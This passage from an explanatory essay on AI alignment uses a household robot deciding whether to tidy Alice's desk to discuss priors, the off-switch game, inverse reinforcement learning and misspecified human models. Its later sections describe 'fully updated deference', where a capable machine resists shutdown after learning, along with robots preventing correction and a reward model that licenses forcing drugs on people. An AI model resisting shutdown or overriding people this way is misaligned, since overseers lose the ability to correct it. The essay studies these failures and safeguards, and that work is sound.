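The penalized robot did far better in both worlds when the true goal included avoiding the side effect, and only slightly worse when the true goal was the exact opposite. This is encouraging because random goals only crudely represent what people want, yet they still prevented the obvious damage. But a grid world has few states, and in a real house a random goal would mostly concern things nobody cares about. Turner and colleagues also warn that a robot that shares its surroundings with people might keep its own options open by stopping them from correcting it.

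### Designing a prior for deference

If the prior has so much influence on whether a robot asks, designers might choose one that makes it ask more. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) raises this as an open question. In its version of the off-switch game, the person first sends the robot a message containing some of their preferences, for example a list of comparisons between risottos with different amounts of butter. The robot starts with a Gaussian process prior, updates it on the message, and then decides whether to defer. Its decision therefore depends on the uncertainty that remains after the update, whereas the original game did not specify where the robot's uncertainty came from.

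They prove that if communication carries any penalty, a robot without uncertainty never defers, even to a perfectly rational person. They also ran 1,000 simulations in which the message contained 30 noisy comparisons. A robot that kept only its single best estimate of the utility function never deferred. Three robots that tracked their uncertainty, each calculating it differently, sometimes deferred, and the method made little difference. Whether a machine defers apparently depends more on its having a posterior at all than on its calculating the posterior exactly.

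Both players in this model know the prior, and the person's utility function is drawn from it. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that designers are unlikely to be in this position. They would like to know how much their results depend on the prior, and whether knowledge about human utilities could help design priors that inherently favor deferring, especially when the stakes are high.

The off-switch game suggests that such a prior can make a robot less useful. The robot with the narrow bell curve tidied without asking because the expected benefit of asking was 0.02 and the penalty was 0.1. Raising the curve's standard deviation from 0.25 to just over 0.5 would make the robot ask, but if the narrow curve was accurate, each question would leave Alice worse off by about 0.08. In simulations of a designer programming a robot for an unknown customer, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that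 the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the true uncertainty. Making it more uncertain strengthened its incentive to wait but reduced its value to the customer, and that value fell faster when the robot had more actions to choose from.

It may be reasonable to accept a loss of 0.08 for protection against errors in the prior, but widening a bell curve is a clumsy way to get that protection. The same prior also governs what the robot infers from Alice's behavior and what it does when it can't reach her, much as the cautious prior that stopped one robot from tidying also made it lock out the cleaner. And a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 still gives almost no probability to a loss of 9.7, so the robot asks more often about desks but is no more alert to the risk of a lost will.

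Designers could instead keep the prior as accurate as they can and have the robot treat questions as less of a burden than they are, or require it to ask before doing anything irreversible. In their later work on incomplete preferences, Benavoli and colleagues treat a command to shut down as part of the message, with a value that doesn't depend on the task, like an emergency stop, so the robot's beliefs about desks don't affect whether it should stop when Alice tells it to.

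## Whether evidence can correct a bad prior

A bad prior would matter much less if evidence reliably corrected it, as many subjective Bayesians hope. That hope looks reasonable in the example of Alice's desk. The robots that started with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2 for w = 0.8 still acted differently after she had tidied once. If she tidies four days in a row, their probabilities rise to 99.6% and 98.6%, and the difference in their priors no longer affects what they do.

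### When opinions merge

In 1962 the mathematicians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general result of this kind. Suppose two observers see the same endless series of observations and update by Bayes' rule, and neither rules out anything the other considers possible. At each point, find the future event on whose probability they differ most. Blackwell and Dubins showed that this largest difference,

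max |P(A | data so far) − Q(A | data so far)| over all future events A,

shrinks to zero with probability one, according to both observers.

QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online economics lecture, simulates two observers of a biased coin. In the Alice example, the observers are two robots. One starts out expecting her to tidy on 11% of days and the other on 89%, when the true rate is 65%. After 600 days, their forecasts for the next day differ by only about 1 percentage point. The largest difference between the probabilities they give to any future event falls more slowly, from 0.99 to 0.23, because they still disagree about her exact long-run rate. By QuantEcon's approximation, it would take nearly 14,000 days to fall to 0.05.

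Philosophers have questioned how much the theorem proves. Nielsen and Stewart point out in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* that the theorem assumes a good deal of agreement, because two people must already agree on what is possible, and rationality doesn't require that. Cromwell's rule can't guarantee this agreement, because when an unknown quantity varies continuously, some possibilities must get a probability of zero. The theorem also describes what the two people expect, so they may never agree if events take a course to which they gave zero probability.

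Limited shared evidence can even make reasonable observers disagree more. The table adapts an example by Nielsen and Stewart in which both robots learn that Alice never has visitors.

| What Alice wants | Robot 1 before | Robot 1 after | Robot 2 before | Robot 2 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tidy desk, for her own sake | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| A tidy desk, to impress visitors | 1/4 | 0 | 1/12 | 0 |
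| An untidy desk, because her piles have an order | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| An untidy desk, to look busy to visitors | 1/4 | 0 | 1/6 | 0 |

Before the news, one robot thought there was a 42% chance that she wanted a tidy desk, and the other thought there was a 58% chance. Afterwards the first robot's estimate is 33% and the second's is 67%, and neither has made a mistake.

### Two reasons for leaving papers out

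More evidence would eventually settle the robots' disagreement about visitors, but some disagreements last forever. Suppose Alice leaves papers on her desk on nine days out of ten. Perhaps she likes them there, or perhaps she wants them put away and forgets. A robot gives these explanations prior odds of 1 to 9, and its model predicts papers on the desk 90% of the time under either. It watches for 100 days and sees papers on 90 of them. Then

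posterior odds = (1/9) × (0.9⁹⁰ × 0.1¹⁰) / (0.9⁹⁰ × 0.1¹⁰) = 1/9.

The odds are still 1 to 9, and they would be 1 to 9 after a million days.

As before, tidying is worth 0.4 if Alice wants it and −0.8 if she doesn't. This robot values tidying at 0.28 and puts the papers away. Another robot, which started with odds of 9 to 1, values tidying at −0.68 and leaves them. Both robots make the same predictions about what they will see tomorrow, as the theorem of Blackwell and Dubins requires. In the version Nielsen and Stewart discuss, agreement extends to every question only if the evidence eventually settles every question, and watching Alice's desk never settles why the papers are there.

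Hypotheses that are nearly indistinguishable are almost as bad as ones that are completely indistinguishable. Suppose Alice would leave papers out on 90% of days if she likes them there, and on 89% of days if she is forgetful. If she does in fact like them there, but the AI starts with odds of 1 to 9 against that hypothesis, it would need about 8,400 days of evidence on average, or 23 years, to reach odds of 9 to 1 in favor.

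The robots can keep disagreeing even when their hypotheses make clearly different predictions, if they are slightly unsure what each hypothesis predicts. *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) proves that in any standard model where two observers would come to agree, adding an arbitrarily small amount of this uncertainty can make both nearly certain that their beliefs will end up substantially different.

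Suppose two robots both start out 10% sure that Alice likes her papers out and 90% sure that she forgets to put them away. If she forgets, both expect papers out on about 60% of days. If she likes them out, one robot expects 89–91% and the other 86–88%. Under either explanation, each robot also reserves 1% of its probability for her rate being anything at all. Alice does like her papers out, and leaves them out on 90% of days. After 100 days, both robots are about 99% sure that she likes them out. After many thousands of days, the first robot is even surer, but 90% clearly fits neither of the second robot's expectations. The second robot then relies on its 1% reserve, which favors neither explanation, so it returns to its prior of 10%. A smaller reserve would only delay this.

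It is hard to call the second robot unreasonable. Acemoglu and colleagues imagine a university president who hears that a journal publishes only exceptional work. Three or five papers in it would help a candidate for promotion, but 2,000 would make the president doubt that description. The researchers also found that agreement survives small doubts when an observer's probabilities for surprising frequencies fall off as fast as a bell curve's, but can fail when they fall off more slowly. Designers of household robots are unlikely to have evidence about how quickly these probabilities fall off.

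### Which rewards behavior can separate

The papers' example has only two hypotheses. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which reward functions a machine could tell apart with unlimited data and a correct model of the person.

| What the machine observes | What it still can't determine |
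|---|---|
| Everything a perfectly rational person might do | any difference that leaves the best actions unchanged |
| Everything a noisily rational person might do | "potential shaping", and how an action's reward depends on its result |
| Error-free comparisons between stretches of behavior | at least the scale of the rewards |
| Noisily rational comparisons between stretches of behavior | only rewards for events that can't happen |

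Potential shaping works like a deposit. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state s, and replace the reward for moving from s to s′ with

R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. Alice now gains Φ whenever she enters a state and gives it back when she leaves. Over a whole sequence of moves these terms cancel, except for −Φ at the starting state, which she can't change. Her behavior is therefore the same with or without the deposit.

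Mistakes reveal more than perfect answers, so the last two rows of the table may seem the wrong way round. The choices of someone who never errs show only which option is better for them. How often a noisily rational person errs also shows how strong the preference is, provided that the machine knows exactly how errors depend on the stakes.

These limits remain in newer work. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a similar result for continuous states and actions, where behavior determines rewards only up to potential shaping and changes to events that never occur. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the general reason, which is that no estimation method can choose between two reward functions from the data alone if both lead to the same distribution of data.

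This ambiguity is often harmless, because an AI can use any reward function that fits a noisily rational Alice's behavior and still advise her correctly about her present office. But it may advise her badly elsewhere. Suppose that when she opens her window, her papers stay put half the time and blow away the other half. From her choices, the AI can infer that opening the window is worth 1 on average. It can't tell whether opening it is worth 3 when the papers stay and −1 when they blow away, or the reverse. In a new office without a draft, the papers always stay, so opening the window is worth 3 in the first case and −1 in the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that, when rewards can depend on results in this way, observed behavior doesn't limit how high or low an action's value could be wherever the new environment responds to it differently from the old one.

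A machine then has to choose among the reward functions that fit the evidence. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) points out that most existing methods pick one arbitrarily and act as if it were correct. It proposes choosing the action with the smallest worst-case loss over all the reward functions that fit. If only the two explanations of the window are possible, the robot should open it with probability 3/4, which limits its expected loss to 0.75. Lazzati and Metelli call this minimized worst-case loss the "uninformativeness" of the evidence for the task. It is useful to know before deploying a robot, because a high value means that the designers need a different kind of evidence, however much they already have. As with other worst-case methods, designers must still decide which rewards to consider possible.

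### Errors in the model of the person

So far the robot's model of how Alice chooses has been correct, or nearly so. In practice it will be wrong in many ways. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked whether a nearly correct model gives nearly correct rewards. They studied methods that use no prior and pick the single reward function that makes the observed behavior most probable.

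Their pessimistic result covers tasks with continuous actions, such as steering. For any set of observations and any assumed model of the person, they can construct a true model that is arbitrarily close to the assumed one but leads to a huge error in the inferred reward. The squared error is more than half the maximum that the range of possible rewards allows, so it can be arbitrarily large if that range is unbounded. Every observed action is the one the person was most likely to take, so unlucky data doesn't explain the error. However, the true model differs from the assumed one only at the exact actions in the data, and a real person is unlikely to behave that way.

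Their optimistic result excludes such cases by requiring "strong log-concavity". Roughly, as the reward for chocolate rises, a person who has come to prefer chocolate to vanilla must not switch back. Then

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model,

where the error in the model is a relative entropy and c measures how sharply the evidence favors the best-fitting reward. Halving the model's error halves the bound. Hong and colleagues found the same pattern in small grid worlds and a moon-landing game, including with data from real players. However, the bound is loose when c is small, and they assume that the data single out one best reward function. Alice's papers violate that assumption.

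Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, criticize this assumption, calling log-concavity opaque. They also object to measuring error by the numerical distance between two reward functions, since doubling every reward changes the numbers but not what anyone should do. Their own measure compares how reward functions rank possible behaviors. Using it, they prove that an arbitrarily small mistake about how much a person discounts the future can lead a machine to a reward function almost unrelated to the true one.

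Alice's deposits cancel only at the correct discount factor. Suppose she discounts by 0.90 per day and the robot assumes 0.89. A deposit that should cancel leaves behind 0.01 × Φ each time she enters a state. If Φ is 1,000 times as large as her ordinary rewards, these remainders are ten times as large as those rewards and dominate what the robot infers. A smaller mistake has the same effect if Φ is larger. Small mistakes about how actions lead to results can do similar damage. A mistake about β rescales the rewards but doesn't change the ranking of behaviors. The rescaling can still mislead a robot that weighs Alice's preferences against the annoyance of an interruption.

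These are worst cases, and few people have deposits a thousand times larger than everything else they care about. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible reward functions might avoid the problem, as long as the restriction doesn't exclude the true one. But a designer who restricts them, or makes the extreme ones improbable, is choosing a prior, and the evidence corrects that prior only if it was already fairly sensible.

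Real errors in the model can also be much larger than 0.01. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reviews research suggesting that people discount the future in a different pattern from the one most models assume. Models also commonly misrepresent the options a person has. If Alice's filing cabinet is locked and the robot doesn't know it, the robot will conclude that she prefers her papers on the desk. The same review reports an experimental study in which wrong models of the person led to large errors in the inferred reward, while better models reduced them, which is encouraging if one can find out how the model is wrong.

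Several papers from 2026 deal with particular errors:

- **People who are still learning.** *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) finds that it isn't enough to know that someone's choices approach the best ones over time, because those choices may reveal too little about the options the person rejects. If the person is noisily rational throughout, one can limit the error, depending on how often they visit each situation.
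- **People with different information.** In *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026), a mistaken model of what someone could know adds its own term to the error in the reward, on top of the error from having limited data. With that model fixed, collecting more comparisons reduces only the error from limited data.
- **Biased comparisons.** *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) concerns language models that learn from people's choices between answers. It proposes varying β between comparisons, so that a choice likely to reflect a bias counts for less.

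*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) calculates how many comparisons a machine needs to learn someone's preferences over n items. When pairs are chosen at random, the number grows in proportion to n log n if the machine's model of the person's choices is correct, and n² if it is incorrect. For 500 items, the growth switches to n² when the model's choice probabilities are off by about 0.00002, far less than anyone could hope for with real people. Choosing the pairs carefully can restore n log n growth, but only if the designer knows how large the model's error is.

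### Is the prior or the updating rule the real problem?

Stuart Armstrong concluded in *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?* that a prior over preferences is "of little use". He thinks the rule for updating it is nearly the whole problem. A machine cannot simply observe preferences, so it needs an assumption that connects them to behavior, which Armstrong calls a bridging law.

The usual bridging law is that people know their own reward function and pursue it noisily. Armstrong thinks this is false, and dangerous in a capable machine. If a machine gives someone heroin, that person will seek more heroin, and under the bridging law this is evidence that they want it. A truer assumption is that people have an imperfect idea of what they want and pursue it with biases, but this is too vague to use until someone specifies the imperfections and biases. Armstrong concludes that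 designers need a joint prior over reward functions and the ways people act on them. He considers this prior essentially the same as the extra assumptions that his work with Mindermann showed to be necessary.

Rohin Shah agreed that a machine with the wrong model may learn the wrong preferences, but denied that an optimal player of an assistance game would manipulate what it learns. Such a player is Bayesian, so it can't expect its own actions to push its beliefs in a direction it chose beforehand. Suppose a robot gives a probability of 0.5 to Alice wanting a tidy desk, and can phrase a question so that she says yes whatever she wants. A rule that treats every yes like an observed act of tidying would raise the probability to 0.80, so a robot that scored itself by this rule would have a reason to ask the loaded question. In an assistance game, the robot knows that Alice would say yes either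 way, so the probability stays at 0.5 and the robot gains nothing by asking.

Armstrong answered that a fixed reward function can lead to the same behavior as manipulation. People might refuse heroin when asked first but demand it after someone has forced it on them. One reward function that fits both facts gives a high reward for respecting a refusal if the machine asks, and for supplying heroin if it doesn't. A machine that believed people had this reward function could force the drug on them without rigging anything. Shah replied that his point was only about rigging, and that a bad prior or updating rule can certainly lead to bad behavior in other ways.

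Shah is right about manipulation within the game, and Armstrong is right that this offers little protection when the model of people is wrong. But the phrase "of little use" is misleading about priors. In the example of Alice's papers, the updating rule can't distinguish liking from forgetting, so the prior odds determine the conclusion. Armstrong's joint prior over wants and mistakes also requires someone to choose how probable each combination is.

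### Fully updated deference

Uncertainty seemed to offer some protection against such errors, since an uncertain robot has a reason to let Alice switch it off. Critics reply that this reason disappears as the robot learns, a problem they call "fully updated deference".

Suppose a machine considers three utility functions and believes that its programmers know which is correct. It starts to act on the first and sees them reach for the off switch. It infers that the first is wrong, and if leaving the programmers in control would score reasonably well on both of the others, it may prefer to let them take over. But it could also avoid being shut down, keep observing people until it has learned all it can, and then act on its conclusions. A machine much more capable than its programmers will expect this to work out better. It may resist shutdown even before it has finished learning, because it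 foresees that it will not need to defer later.

Designers can't easily avoid this problem by making the machine's uncertainty impossible to resolve. If nothing people do is evidence about the correct utility function, an attempt to switch the machine off isn't evidence either. Once the machine expects to learn nothing more, it acts on the average of the remaining hypotheses and has as much reason to protect its prior from changes as it would to protect a fixed goal.

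The robot that thinks Alice forgets her papers is 90% sure that she wants them put away. If it models her decisions as noisily rational with β = 2, it tidies without asking whenever it is more than 84% sure. After a hundred days of watching her, it is still 90% sure, so it still doesn't ask. If she objects anyway, and the robot treats an objection like any other choice, two objections lower its confidence to about 56%, and it stops tidying without asking. But if its model implies that a forgetful Alice would object just as often, out of annoyance, her objections don't change its confidence and the error is permanent.

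The alignment researcher Paul Christiano reads the argument as limited. Many researchers want machines that accept correction ("corrigible" machines) because they doubt that anyone can write down a procedure that learns human values correctly in the limit of unlimited data. They hope that corrigibility will make such a procedure unnecessary. On Christiano's reading, fully updated deference shows that uncertainty about utility can't do this, because the outcome after all the updating still depends on whether the procedure was right. One can still be optimistic if the limit is far away. Christiano reports that Russell thinks cognitive science may keep up with AI, so that the best available prior is always good enough for the machines that exist at the time. Christiano finds this mostly plausible for a brief period, or if AI systems do much of the cognitive science.

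Defenders of the uncertainty approach reply that the standard example assumes a bad prior, because the programmers' true utility function isn't among the machine's three hypotheses. If it were included, and the machine's beliefs were accurate, the machine would refuse to shut down only when shutting down really was worse for people. On this view, the problem of fully updated deference combines two familiar ones: specifying a prior that includes the truth, and building capable machines whose beliefs stay accurate. Shah also finds the argument unconvincing because a machine with the right distribution would be aligned even if it wasn't corrigible. Critics answer that greater capability won't correct a bad prior, because the prior and the updating rule partly determine what the machine counts as a mistake.

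The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Both accept that a machine with a good enough prior and model of people doesn't need an off switch, and that a machine without them may ignore the switch. The argument therefore gives strong reason not to rely on uncertainty as a safeguard, since a safeguard should work when the prior is wrong, but little reason not to use uncertainty to learn what people want. Designers can look for safeguards that don't depend on the prior. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a way to modify any goal so that a machine pursuing it accepts shutdown without needing to be uncertain about human utility. *The Veto Variable* discusses Christiano's suggestion that training that rewards deference and penalizes avoiding shutdown might make accepting correction a stable trait.

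### Evidence that would tell the hypotheses apart

More of the same evidence won't reveal why Alice leaves papers out, but a reminder might. Suppose that after a reminder, a forgetful Alice leaves them out only 30% of the time, while an Alice who likes them there still does so 90% of the time. Each reminder that she ignores then triples the odds that she likes them there:

1 to 9 → 1 to 3 → 1 to 1 → 3 to 1 → 9 to 1.

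The robot can learn from four ignored reminders what it could not learn from a million days of watching her. It could also ask her on Sunday whether a cleaner should put her papers away during the week, since forgetting wouldn't affect that choice.

Both methods change Alice's situation so that the hypotheses predict different behavior. Skalse and colleagues recommend the same approach for reward functions in general and suggest observing people in several environments. They prove that combining two sources of data reduces the ambiguity if each can rule out something the other can't, but most sources leave similar things undetermined in a single environment. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), if the environments differ enough in how actions lead to results, a learned reward function will transfer to new environments even when the data don't identify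 it completely. Observing Alice on still days as well as windy ones would show whether she minds the papers blowing away when she opens her window.

Other evidence comes from outside her choices. If she looks surprised to find yesterday's papers on the desk, she probably forgot them. Information about what she knew and which options she had, such as whether the filing cabinet was locked, helps to distinguish what she wanted from what kept her from getting it.

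The robot still needs a model to interpret all of this evidence. It can learn from the reminders because it assumes that a forgetful person usually responds to them. If Alice wants the papers put away but ignores reminders because she is busy, the robot will become confident in the wrong explanation after four days. Designers can guard against this by combining kinds of evidence that are unlikely to mislead in the same way, such as a reminder, a question on Sunday and a week in which a cleaner puts the papers away. If Alice ignores the reminders, tells the robot on Sunday that she wants a clear desk, and then thanks the cleaner, the designers should doubt their assumption about reminders.
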